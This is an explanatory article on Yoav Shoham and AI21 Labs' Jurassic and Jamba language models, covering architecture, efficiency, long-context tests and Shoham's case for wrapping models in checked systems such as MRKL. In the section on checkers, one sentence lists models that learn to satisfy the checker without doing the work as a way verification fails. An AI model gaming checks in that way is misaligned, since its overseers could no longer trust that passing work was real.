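# Yoav Shoham and AI21's Jurassic and Jamba language models

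## Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs and the Jurassic models

Yoav Shoham (born 1956) is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of AI21 Labs, a company in Tel Aviv. AI21 built two families of language models, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants. It offered the Jurassic models, starting in 2021, only as a paid service. The Jamba models followed in 2024, and anyone can download them. Shoham and the company say their work stands out for its efficiency (less computing for the same text), reliability (acceptable answers consistently, not just on average) and openness (who may obtain a model and run it). The efficiency claim is the oldest, dating from the first Jurassic model.

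Shoham studied at the Technion in Haifa, earned a doctorate at Yale in 1987 and then spent some thirty years at Stanford, working on artificial intelligence, logic and game theory. During that time he started and sold three companies: TradingDynamics, which Ariba bought in 2000, and Katango and Timeful, both of which Google bought. He was the first chair of the AI Index, which measures how the field of AI is developing, according to the author biography in VentureBeat's *Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs*. In an April 2026 interview, Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, he called himself "an academic who is also an entrepreneur."

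Shoham founded AI21 in 2017 with Ori Goshen, a serial entrepreneur, and Amnon Shashua, a computer science professor best known for the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shoham told Calcalist that the founders started with a thesis about "deep statistical learning", and that Shashua joined on the condition that he take an active part. The first product, Wordtune, came out in October 2020. It is a writing assistant that corrects and rephrases sentences using AI21's own language models.

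Recent published totals for the money AI21 has raised range from about $336 million to almost $700 million, and the lower figure is better supported. In August 2021 the company had raised $35 million and had 60 employees, according to Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*. On 21 November 2023 AI21 (2023) announced that it had completed a $208 million round at a valuation of $1.4 billion, which brought the total to $336 million. During 2025 the press widely reported another $300 million from Google and Nvidia, but that round never closed, according to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*. Several later totals appear to count it. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* gave almost $700 million on 30 December 2025, and Calcalist's April 2026 interview gave about $600 million. In July 2026 Orbach (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של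 יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* ("After layoffs of more than 60% of the employees"), gave $636 million. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*, also published in July 2026, gave about $336 million.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next, so a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 runs.

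The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends text to those servers and gets the model's text back.

Nearly all large language models of 2021 were Transformers. A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, whose number is its depth. Each layer contains an operation called attention, through which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. From the list for token *i* the layer computes a query *q*, and from the list for each token *j* up to that point a key *k* and a value *v*. The result for token *i* is then

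Σⱼ softmaxⱼ( *qᵢ·kⱼ* / √*a* ) *vⱼ*

where *a* is the length of the queries and keys, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. In words: the better an earlier token's key matches the query, the more of its value goes into the result. Because the layer compares every token with all earlier ones, the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the rest of the layer's work grows in proportion to it. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. For Jurassic-1 it was 2,048.

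### A shallower, wider network

AI21 released Jurassic-1 in August 2021 in two sizes, J1-Large with 7.5 billion parameters and J1-Jumbo with 178 billion. AI21 compared them with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released a year earlier. In *Jurassic-1*, the white paper that Shoham co-wrote, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) call the pair "baseline models" inspired by GPT-3. They trained the models on 300 billion tokens of publicly available text, partly imitating the composition of OpenAI's training data. They also used OpenAI's training settings, but changed the vocabulary and the shape of the larger network.

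The shape came from a theoretical paper, *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), in which Levine, Wies and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. Shashua was one of the five authors, as was Or Sharir, who later worked on Jurassic-1. They measured a network's capacity by its separation rank, which reflects how complex a relationship the network can represent between two groups of its inputs. They proved that, up to a certain depth, this rank grows double-exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with width, so adding layers raises capacity far more than adding width. That threshold is low, rising only with the logarithm of the width, and beyond it depth and width help about equally.

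The proof applies to a simplified network, without softmax and some other standard parts. Levine and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary Transformers of 6 to 48 layers, and found that a deep network can do worse than a shallower, wider one with the same number of parameters. They extrapolated the fitted curve to 175 billion parameters and projected that GPT-3, which is twice as deep as the deepest network they trained, had too many layers.

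| Network | Layers | Width | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 50,000 |
| Projected optimum at 175B | 80 | 13,500 | – |
| J1-Jumbo | 76 | 13,824 | 256,000 |

AI21 used 76 layers rather than 80 for hardware reasons. The width must equal the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) times the size of each, here 96 × 144, and the layers must divide into stages that give the processors equal work.

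A Transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters. By this formula, GPT-3's layers total 173.9 billion parameters and Jumbo's total 174.3 billion, nearly the same despite the new shape. Jumbo's advertised lead of 3 billion parameters therefore comes almost entirely from its larger vocabulary, which takes up 3.6 billion, rather than from the layers that do the processing. Shoham told Globes at the launch that AI21 had equalled GPT-3 and was in certain areas "even better and larger".

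AI21 used the theory where it also saved time, but did not apply it to J1-Large. That model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same as the GPT-3 version of similar size, although Levine and colleagues had projected an optimum of 54 layers for it. Layers run one after another, so adding more would probably have made J1-Large slower.

### Fewer tokens for the same text

GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each a word or part of one. Lieber and colleagues made theirs five times as large and let a token span several words, so it included whole phrases and names such as "bank accounts", "Higgs boson", "ever so slightly" and "National Public Radio".

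If each word is one token and the full stop is ignored, a vocabulary without phrases needs eleven tokens for the sentence "National Public Radio reported that bank accounts grew ever so slightly". With the phrases just listed, six are enough: *National Public Radio*, *reported*, *that*, *bank accounts*, *grew*, *ever so slightly*. The model runs once for each token it writes, so it runs six times instead of eleven. A network of GPT-3's depth would go through 11 × 96 = 1,056 layers in sequence to write the sentence, and one of Jumbo's depth would go through 6 × 76 = 456. Each of Jumbo's layers is wider and does more arithmetic, but a graphics processor can do much of that arithmetic at the same time, whereas it must finish one layer before starting the next.

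I chose the words to suit the point; ordinary text gains less.

On English prose from five sources, Lieber and colleagues counted an average of 0.163 tokens per byte (roughly one letter) for the Jurassic tokenizer, 28% fewer than the 0.227 for GPT-3's. A window of 2,048 tokens therefore held 39% more English text. On computer code and scientific papers, the Jurassic tokenizer used about 21% fewer tokens. Storing the longer vocabulary took 2% of all parameters, and computing a probability for each entry took some extra work.

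The white paper reports that, on identical hardware, Jumbo's architecture alone was 1.5% faster than GPT-3's per training step, 7% faster at processing text in batches and up to 23% faster at generating it. The shorter token count should make queries up to 1.4 times as fast, and the two effects together should make them "nearly 1.8×" as fast. Multiplying 1.39 by 1.23 gives only 1.7; the higher figure is right if "23%" means 23% less time. These figures compare architectures and do not measure how long customers of AI21 or OpenAI actually waited.

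### The comparison with GPT-3

Lieber and colleagues tested quality in three ways, using OpenAI's paid API to access GPT-3. OpenAI did not state the sizes of the models it offered there, so the researchers inferred from the scores that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter version.

They first measured how well each model predicted documents from 19 collections, including web pages, court opinions, novels and code. They scored per byte because the two models' tokens differ in length. Jumbo predicted better on all but three collections, with an average log-probability of −0.488 per byte against −0.564 (closer to zero is better). Its lead was widest on e-mail and mathematics problems, followed by code. The white paper does not break down the training data, so it is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from a better model and how much from training data that more closely resembled the test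 documents.

Jumbo and Davinci both averaged 66.7% on ten sets of questions given without worked examples. Jumbo scored higher on three sets, the same on two and lower on five. Its largest lead, 62.8% to 57.4% on a test of logical entailment, was a difference of fifteen answers out of 277. Lieber and colleagues also found that small changes in formatting affected scores. Writing "question:" or "Q:" instead of "Question:", and adding or removing a blank line, moved Jumbo's result on one science test between 47.5% and 49.7%, and most of the gaps between the two models are no larger than this 2.2-point range.

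The last test put solved examples into the prompt. On two text-classification tasks, J1-Large's vocabulary let it fit in more examples than GPT-3's window allowed, which raised its accuracy. AI21 reported this result only for J1-Large, the small model, and chose tasks with many categories, where extra examples help most.

So Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3's accuracy with less computation per page of text. The question-answering scores show no sign that the new shape made the large model more capable. An outside commentator wrote in *New GPT-3 competitor* that it was remarkable how little the model went beyond GPT-3, since earlier trends pointed to a successor at least ten times the size. These results compare models from 2020 and 2021 and do not show how AI21 stands against current systems.

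### Open sign-up, closed weights

AI21 sold Jurassic-1 through AI21 Studio, a website and API where developers could also train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples. Anyone could sign up, while OpenAI was still restricting GPT-3 to a closed beta. Shoham told The Jerusalem Post that "now anyone" could build applications, naming publishers, students and artists among others. In its launch post, *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, AI21 said it wanted to "democratize access" and presented the model's large vocabulary as a way to reduce computation and delay.

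Customers could use the model only through AI21's service, so they could not inspect it, run it on private machines or keep it if AI21 withdrew it. AI21 published the code of its test suite, so others could repeat the evaluation through the API. The weights filled more than 356 gigabytes, and the largest graphics processors at the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so few people could have used the weights even if AI21 had released them.

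Jurassic-2 followed in March 2023, in three sizes named Large, Grande and Jumbo, with five new APIs for businesses. AI21 promised faster responses, support for more languages and better instruction-following. In Calcalist's *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race*, Goshen said the company had been the first to give "open access" to large language models, meaning access without a waiting list.

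Jurassic-2 differed from Jurassic-1 mainly in its training. AI21 had trained Jurassic-1 only to predict the next token. For Jurassic-2 it added instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers guide further training. It also used 1.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as for Jurassic-1. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), a report for an index of how much AI developers disclose, gives these details. Until then AI21 had not published the amount of data, its sources, the computing used (6 × 10²³ operations, over eight weeks) or the hardware.

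Even in 2024, AI21 did not disclose the copyright or licence status of the training data, whether it contained personal information, or who employed the people who worked on it and at what wages. Outsiders had no access to the data. Some of AI21's answers to Stanford CRFM are hard to reconcile. It said that it had neither augmented the data nor filtered it for harmful content, and that no third parties took part in development, but elsewhere in the same report it described outside organisations working on filtering and augmentation. AI21 did not release Jurassic-2's weights, just as it had not released Jurassic-1's, and instead sold access to the model. Calcalist reported that AI21 stopped selling standalone models in May 2026.

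## Efficiency: how Jamba combines attention, Mamba layers and experts

Jurassic-1 saved computation mostly by using fewer tokens for the same text. With Jamba, in 2024, AI21 turned to a different cost, that of handling long texts. "Efficiency" can mean four things here, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

- memory: the space that the weights take up, plus the working data for the text in hand
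- speed: how long one user waits for an answer (latency), and how many tokens a machine handles per second (throughput)
- training cost: the computing needed to produce the model
- price per task: what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, counting failed attempts

AI21's technical papers contain plenty of evidence on memory and speed, a little on training cost and none on price per task.

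### Why long texts are expensive

An attention layer compares each new token with all earlier ones. The software stores the earlier tokens' keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. The cache grows with every token, and the layer must read all of it to process the next one. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons per attention head, or 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000.

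Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the text at all. Older recurrent networks instead condensed everything read so far into a state of fixed size. This made them efficient to run, but they lost distant details and were slow to train because each step could not start until the previous one had finished.

Gu and Dao's Mamba layer also keeps a state of fixed size, but can be trained in parallel. For each channel (one of the numbers that represent a token inside the layer) it computes

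*hₜ* = *Āₜ hₜ₋₁* + *B̄ₜ xₜ*  and  *yₜ* = *Cₜ hₜ*

*xₜ* is the input at token *t*, *hₜ* is the state and *yₜ* is the output. *Āₜ* sets how much of the old state is kept, *B̄ₜ* how much of the new input is added and *Cₜ* what the layer reads out from the state. In earlier state-space models, these three were the same for every token. Gu and Dao made them depend on the token, so the layer can keep some inputs and ignore others.

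In the simplest case, the state is a single number that decays at a fixed rate of 1. *Ā* is then e^(−Δ) and *B̄* is 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is a step size that the layer computes from the current token. If Δ is 0.1, the new state is about 90% old state and 10% new input. If Δ is 3, it is about 5% old state and 95% new input. So training can produce a layer that ignores filler words and resets its state when the subject changes.

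A Mamba layer cannot look up a detail that has dropped out of its state. In *RULER*, a set of tests for long texts, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a pure Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters scored far below the Transformer Llama 2 7B on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and got much worse at 8,000. The Transformer was two and a half times as large, so the gap does not come from the architecture alone.

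### The router and its experts

After the attention or Mamba operation, each layer passes every token through a feed-forward network. These networks hold most of a model's weights. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts. A small router multiplies the list of numbers representing the token by a learned matrix to get a score for each expert, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring experts.

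Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, is AI21's main point of comparison. For each token, it runs two of the eight experts in a layer. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes how softmax turns the two highest scores into weights. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 73% and 27%. Jamba also uses two experts per token, but it has 16 in each MoE layer.

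Shoham co-wrote *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the design. The model's building block has eight layers. The order below follows Hugging Face's *Jamba model configuration*, the settings file on the site where AI21 publishes the model's weights.

| Layer in the block | First operation | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mamba | ordinary network |
| 2 | Mamba | 2 of 16 experts |
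| 3 | Mamba | ordinary network |
| 4 | Mamba | 2 of 16 experts |
| 5 | attention | ordinary network |
| 6 | Mamba | 2 of 16 experts |
| 7 | Mamba | ordinary network |
| 8 | Mamba | 2 of 16 experts |

The first Jamba stacks four of these blocks, for a total of 32 layers, four of them attention. It has 52 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. Nearly all of the difference comes from experts that the token doesn't use. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, for a total of 176 million parameters. The model's 256 experts hold 45 billion parameters, and the 32 that each token passes through hold 5.6 billion.

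Experts reduce arithmetic but not memory use, because any of them may be used for the next token and the machine has to hold all 52 billion parameters. Later models use a smaller share of their weights. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts and uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters, or 11% of them, compared with 23% for Jamba.

### The KV cache, worked out

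Jamba's attention layers have 32 query heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values. The width of 4,096 divided by 32 heads gives 128 numbers per head. With two bytes per number, each attention layer stores

2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes per token.

Jamba's context window is 262,144 tokens (256K). At that length, the key-value cache takes 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) per attention layer, so Jamba's four attention layers need 4 GiB. Mixtral's attention layers have the same number and size of key-value heads, but all 32 of its layers use attention, so it would need 32 GiB.

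The states of the 28 Mamba layers add very little memory. Each state holds 16 numbers for each of 8,192 channels. At two bytes per number, that is 256 KiB, as much as one attention layer stores for 64 tokens. All 28 states together take 7 MiB, however long the text is.

The comparison at 256K tokens is only a calculation, because Mixtral supports just 32K. At 32K, Mixtral's cache takes 4 GiB and Jamba's would take 0.5 GiB. Jamba's cache is one-eighth the size, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

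Even so, the saving lets Jamba handle longer texts on a single processor. Its weights, stored at one byte each, take up 52 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a large graphics processor. Lieber and colleagues report that the rest has room for a text of 140,000 tokens, twice as long as Mixtral could handle on the same processor and seven times as long as Llama 2 70B could.

### Why one attention layer in eight

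To choose the ratio of attention to Mamba layers, Lieber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and no experts on 250 billion tokens each. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a passage, pure attention scored 62.4 and pure Mamba 62.6. Hybrids with one attention layer to every three or every seven Mamba layers both scored 65.1. The two hybrids also scored almost the same on other tests, so AI21 chose the one-to-seven ratio, which needs less compute. When the models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens, the hybrid again did best on most measures, but it scored 58.8 on the reasoning test WinoGrande, against 59.7 for pure attention.

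Pure Mamba has a weakness that those averages don't show. On IMDB, where a model has to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" after seeing some labelled examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba model scored 48.8, against 84.1 for attention and 90.9 for the hybrid. It often gave reasonable judgements of the films, such as "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10", instead of using the two labels. Mamba also fell behind on two reading-comprehension tests, where the hybrid came close to attention but did not beat it.

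Lieber and colleagues conjecture that models without attention have trouble with in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier research had tied this ability to "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier passage like the present one and copy what followed it. They found 12 such heads across the three attention layers of their hybrid model, and they show one that attends to the labels of the earlier reviews just before the model labels a new one. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they do not report testing whether accuracy falls when the heads are switched off.

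The size of the effect depends on the model. *Jamba* (2025), the later conference paper, gives IMDB scores for the 7-billion-parameter models: 64.0 for Mamba, 87.6 for attention and 87.1 for the hybrid. The hybrid no longer leads attention, but pure Mamba is still well behind both.

Adding experts to the 7-billion-parameter hybrid raised its HellaSwag score from 62.5 to 66.0 and its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 15.4 to 18.9. Some of that gain may come from running two experts where the model without experts ran one network. Scaling up also produced very large values inside the Mamba layers, which made the training error jump until AI21 added a step that rescales them.

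### How much faster

Lieber and colleagues found that Jamba had three times Mixtral's throughput in two settings, for different reasons. In one, they ran the models on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processor with 8-bit weights, inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 512, and increased the number of texts processed at once. Mixtral ran out of memory at 16 texts, while Jamba's smaller cache left room for larger batches.

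In the other setting, AI21 used four A100s, full-size weights and one text at a time. All the models ran at similar speeds on short inputs, and Jamba reached three times Mixtral's throughput only at 128,000 tokens, four times the length Mixtral supports. A customer who sends short messages to a lightly used machine should therefore expect little gain. AI21 ran these tests itself, without applying every possible optimization, and advised readers to treat the results as relative. It expected Jamba's lead to grow, because developers had spent six years tuning software for pure Transformers and had not yet done the same for Jamba.

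The speed came with a small loss of quality. Lieber and colleagues compared Jamba with Mixtral on 13 standard tests, and Jamba scored higher on four, the same on one and lower on eight. Most gaps were small, but Mixtral led by 70.6 to 67.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 34.8 to 29.3 on writing code. On five sets of questions about long documents, where Jamba should have had an advantage, it averaged 0.436 and Mixtral 0.434.

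### Jamba 1.5

Later in 2024, AI21 released two models trained to follow instructions. Jamba 1.5 Mini updates the first Jamba and keeps its size and shape. Jamba 1.5 Large has nine blocks and a width of 8,192, and uses 94 billion of its 398 billion parameters per token. Its nine attention layers need 9 GiB of cache at 256K tokens, compared with 80 GiB for the 80 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

At two bytes per parameter, Large's weights would fill 796 gigabytes, more than the 640 on a standard machine with eight processors. AI21's answer was ExpertsInt8, a form of quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). As described in *Jamba-1.5* (2024), it works in three steps:

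1. When the model loads, the software converts the weights of the experts and the ordinary feed-forward networks, over 90% of the total, to 8-bit integers.
2. The processor fetches them from its main memory in this form, which halves the traffic.
3. Just before the multiplication, it converts them back to 16 bits.

ExpertsInt8 reduces the weights to at most about 438 gigabytes. The conversion takes seconds, while many other methods need hours of calibration on sample data. On Nvidia's H100 processors, ExpertsInt8 was as fast as the 8-bit format built into the hardware, and it also runs on the older A100, which lacks that format. AI21 measured no noticeable loss of quality.

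AI21 also tried Mamba-2, a faster successor to the original Mamba layer. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes Mamba-2 in a form where a single decay factor multiplies the whole state, while Mamba-1 has separate decay rates for different parts of the state. This simplification allows a much larger state. In AI21's trials, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Mamba-2 beat Mamba-1 when used alone, but Mamba-1 did better when combined with attention. The researchers guess that a larger state matters less when nearby attention layers have access to the entire text.

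There is little evidence about how efficiently Jamba trains, because AI21 has not disclosed the total computing or the number of tokens used. *Jamba* reports that at 32,000 tokens, attention layers' use of the processors' theoretical capacity fell from 60% to 20%, while Mamba layers stayed near 60%. But AI21 did most of the training on short passages, of 4,000 tokens for Mini and 8,000 for Large, where that advantage is smaller. It trained on long documents in a brief later phase. The saving therefore applies mainly to that phase and to fine-tuning on long texts. AI21 says it was practical to repeat this fine-tuning with different recipes.

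### A long window that works

A model may accept 256K tokens and still make poor use of them. Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER to measure this with 13 artificial tasks, such as finding planted facts among similar decoys, following a chain of variables, listing the most frequent words and answering questions amid irrelevant paragraphs. They define a model's effective length as the longest input on which its average score stays above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B on 4,000 tokens. Only about half of the 17 models they tested scored above this threshold at 32,000 tokens, though all were advertised for at least that length.

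Both Jamba 1.5 models passed RULER at 256K tokens. Large passed clearly with 93.9, while Mini scored 86.1, half a point above the passing threshold. With RULER's usual 500 examples per task, chance can move Mini's average by about 0.4 points. Mini could therefore fall below the threshold in a repeat test, which would reduce its effective length to 128K, where it scored 89.8.

AI21 described the two models as the only ones with a confirmed effective length of 256K. Most of the others in its comparison had windows of 128K or less and could not have qualified. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 94.4 at 128K in the RULER tests by Hsieh and colleagues. AI21 measured 65.1 at 256K, but found that Gemini often refused or failed to answer. AI21 also could not reproduce Gemini's earlier scores at shorter lengths. Hsieh and colleagues caution that they have not shown that RULER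 scores predict performance on real long documents.

On questions about whole novels, Large beat Llama 3.1 70B in the multiple-choice version, 80.4 to 78.2, and lost in the open-ended one, 34.9 to 36.7. Its lead on real books was thus much smaller than on RULER, and on general tests it mostly trailed:

| Test | Jamba 1.5 Large | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 128K tokens | 95.1 | 66.6 | 23.7 |
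| MMLU (knowledge) | 80.0 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 65.5 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 71.3 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 85.5 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 65.4 | 55.7 | 70.4 |

Llama 3.1 70B has fewer parameters than Jamba 1.5 Large, both in total and active per token. On short texts, Jamba therefore does more arithmetic per token and needs more memory, yet it scores lower on most of these tests. Even for a single text of 128K tokens, Llama needs about 180 gigabytes of memory and Jamba 442. Jamba has the advantage when many people send long texts at once. Leaving working memory aside, a 640-gigabyte machine can hold about twelve texts of that length with Llama and more than forty with Jamba.

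### Later versions and other hybrids

AI21 seems to have changed the training more than the architecture in Jamba2, which its documentation dates to January 2026. The Mini version again has 52 billion parameters, and a smaller model has 3 billion, also with a 256K context window. AI21 says it started from Jamba 1.5's pre-training and continued on 500 billion selected tokens, with more mathematics, code, high-quality web text and long documents.

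Other research groups have also combined attention and state-space layers, often in different proportions. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) write that hybrids typically use equal numbers of the two, and that many restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. They trained 17 models under identical conditions, with about 430 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. At the larger size, hybrids consistently beat models with only one kind of layer, which supports AI21's central finding.

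Lee and colleagues' results are less favourable to Jamba's arrangement, in which each layer feeds the next. Models of that type recalled facts better from short texts, but models that ran attention and Mamba side by side and merged their outputs did better on long ones. This may not apply to Jamba, because its attention layers cover the whole text, while those in the study were limited to a window of 2,000 tokens.

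They also found that a model's recall correlates only moderately with its skill at predicting text (0.54) or at common-sense reasoning (0.70), and they criticise the first Jamba paper, among others, for relying on tests of those skills. The criticism is partly fair. Lieber and colleagues did test recall, by hiding a single sentence in up to 256K tokens, and Jamba did very well. But Hsieh and colleagues found that almost every model they tried came close to a perfect score on this kind of test, including many that did badly on harder ones. A developer who needs exact recall from long texts therefore has a reason to keep attention in every layer and accept the larger cache.

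## Reliability: Shoham's case against using a language model alone

An efficient model lowers the cost of each answer, but a business can act on those answers without checking each one only if the model is reliable. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable answers. It differs from capability (the hardest task a model can manage) and from average accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing on any question. If a tester asks every question five times, the consistent model gets 90% of them right all five times and the erratic one only about 59% (0.9⁵). Users can learn to avoid the questions the consistent model gets wrong, but they can't do this with the erratic one.

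Shoham worries mostly about unpredictable failures. In the 2024 Amdocs podcast interview *Beyond experimentation*, he said that people cannot trust a system if they don't know what they will get from it.

### The Fortune article

Shoham (2025), in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, made his fullest case. The article appeared in Fortune in February 2025, and its argument has four steps:

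1. A language model defines a probability distribution, and each answer is a draw from it.
2. Some answers will therefore be wrong, and some of those ridiculous.
3. Businesses cannot bear the cost of such errors.
4. They should therefore use the model only inside an AI system, which adds search, tools such as a calculator, ordinary code and checks on the results.

Shoham compared language models to a box of chocolates and wrote that they would never do arithmetic as reliably as a 1970s HP calculator. He argued that errors hold businesses back, citing an Amazon Web Services (AWS) study in which only 6% of companies' generative AI projects reached production.

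Shoham thought retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, had essentially solved the problem of missing data. Reasoning was harder. A system that projects a company's finances can use a calculator for the arithmetic, but no ready-made tool maps out possible futures and estimates their probabilities.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Shoham granted that this sometimes works, especially in mathematics, where there are clear ways to verify the result. Otherwise he considered them as unpredictable as other language models, and he proposed calling them "large musing models". He thought they searched the huge number of possible chains poorly and could not separate sound reasoning from statistically likely text. He also thought they could not adjust their running time and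 cost to suit the problem. For example, o1 sometimes worked for 30 minutes on one request, at a cost of several dollars.

### Testing the four steps

We can infer little about how often a process fails from the fact that it is random. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers relies on random choices, and each round lets a non-prime through at most one time in four. The chance that a non-prime passes 20 rounds is below one in a trillion. Removing randomness from a language model by always choosing the most probable token makes it repeat its answers, including the wrong ones. The argument therefore needs a measured error rate to get from its first step to its second, and the article gives none.

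How much an error matters depends on the task. At an error rate of 1%, 100,000 answers contain 1,000 mistakes. If each costs $5 to fix, the total is $5,000; if each costs $50,000, it is $50 million. Shoham, an amateur sculptor, drew a similar distinction in his April 2026 interview with Calcalist. He had asked two chatbots about a type of stone, and they gave plausible arguments that could still have been wrong. An error there would have mattered little, but a surgeon who acts on false information may harm a patient. His third step therefore holds only for some uses.

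The 6% figure is weak support. Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* gives it as the share of organisations, not of projects, that have deployed generative AI. Shoham attributed part of the shortfall to a normal learning curve. He also wrote that companies never use language models alone and already embed them in larger systems. If so, the 94% of projects that stalled were mostly AI systems too, and their failure is not evidence that adding a system is enough. He argues that people build these systems by hand and that AI should take over much of the work. That claim is narrower than the article's criticism of "prompt and pray", and it describes the product AI21 launched a month later.

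Shoham expected AI systems to play a major role in business by the end of 2025 and to lead to mass deployment. In April 2026, he told Calcalist that the distance to trustworthy systems was "still significant".

### How much a checker helps

The case for checks is strongest when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now add a checker that catches and repairs 90% of the errors. The failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and all 20 steps succeed 90% of the time. The result depends heavily on how good the checker is:

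| Checker | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Repairs 90% of errors | 90% |
| Repairs 50% of errors | 60% |
| Repairs 90% of errors, but spoils 2% of correct steps | 62% |

A checker may repair only half the errors because it makes some of the same mistakes as the model. This is likely when the checker is the same model or one trained on similar data. Voting has the same weakness. Three independent models that are each right 95% of the time give a correct majority 99.3% of the time, but three that always make the same mistakes stay at 95%.

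Errors can also be correlated from step to step. If every step depends on whether the model understood the request at the start, all 20 steps may succeed together 95% of the time. In the other 5% of runs, every step goes wrong, and a checker that looks at each step separately may not detect a problem.

Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, a framework unrelated to AI21 despite its name, reports simulations in which verification raises reliability geometrically. The ways this can fail include correlated errors, mistakes that compound when a system splits up a task, and models that learn to satisfy the checker without doing the work. *AgentOrch* (2026), a test of models that plan a whole workflow in advance, offers some support for checking in real workflows. Accuracy generally rose when the models revised their plans, and errors that software could detect before running anything were enough to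 obtain 75.5% of the gain.

### MRKL: a router and a calculator

AI21 had been working on such systems since its Jurassic period. In *Language models that reason*, a forecast for 2022, Shoham expected language processing to return to symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules, and combine it with neural networks. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) then described a design of this kind. Its 17 authors included Shoham and Shashua, and it already contains the comparison with a 1970s HP calculator.

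A MRKL (pronounced "miracle") system has a neural network router and a set of modules. Some modules are language models; others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router processes the request, chooses a module and passes it the information it needs. If no module fits, the request goes to the general language model. Developers can add a module without retraining the others, but they have to retrain the router. AI21 built a version called Jurassic-X.

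For a sentence such as "How much is 58 plus 12?", the router has to extract 58, 12 and the operation, and the calculator computes the answer. Karpas and colleagues trained J1-Large to do this extraction on 40 additions of single-digit numbers, then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits, and it made no mistakes. GPT-3, doing the sums itself, had scored 80% with three digits, 26% with four and 9% with five. The comparison shows the value of delegating arithmetic, since Jurassic-X only had to copy the numbers correctly.

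Even with no errors on the addition test's 441 problems, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7%, assuming the trials are independent. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence, which divides three by the number of trials.

The calculator never failed, so every error in the experiments came from the router. A router trained on digits scored 16% on problems with the numbers spelled out, while training on words carried over to digits almost perfectly. After training on single operations, the router handled most two-step problems well but scored 1% on questions like "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". It scored 73% on one wording of division, but that score varied greatly between training runs.

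Karpas and colleagues concluded that developers must train the router carefully for each module. This was still difficult four years later, when *AgentOrch* identified getting arguments and references right as the main obstacle for models that plan workflows. Using a reliable tool therefore shifts the risk of error to the neural network that chooses the tool's input.

### Maestro: plans, candidates and checks

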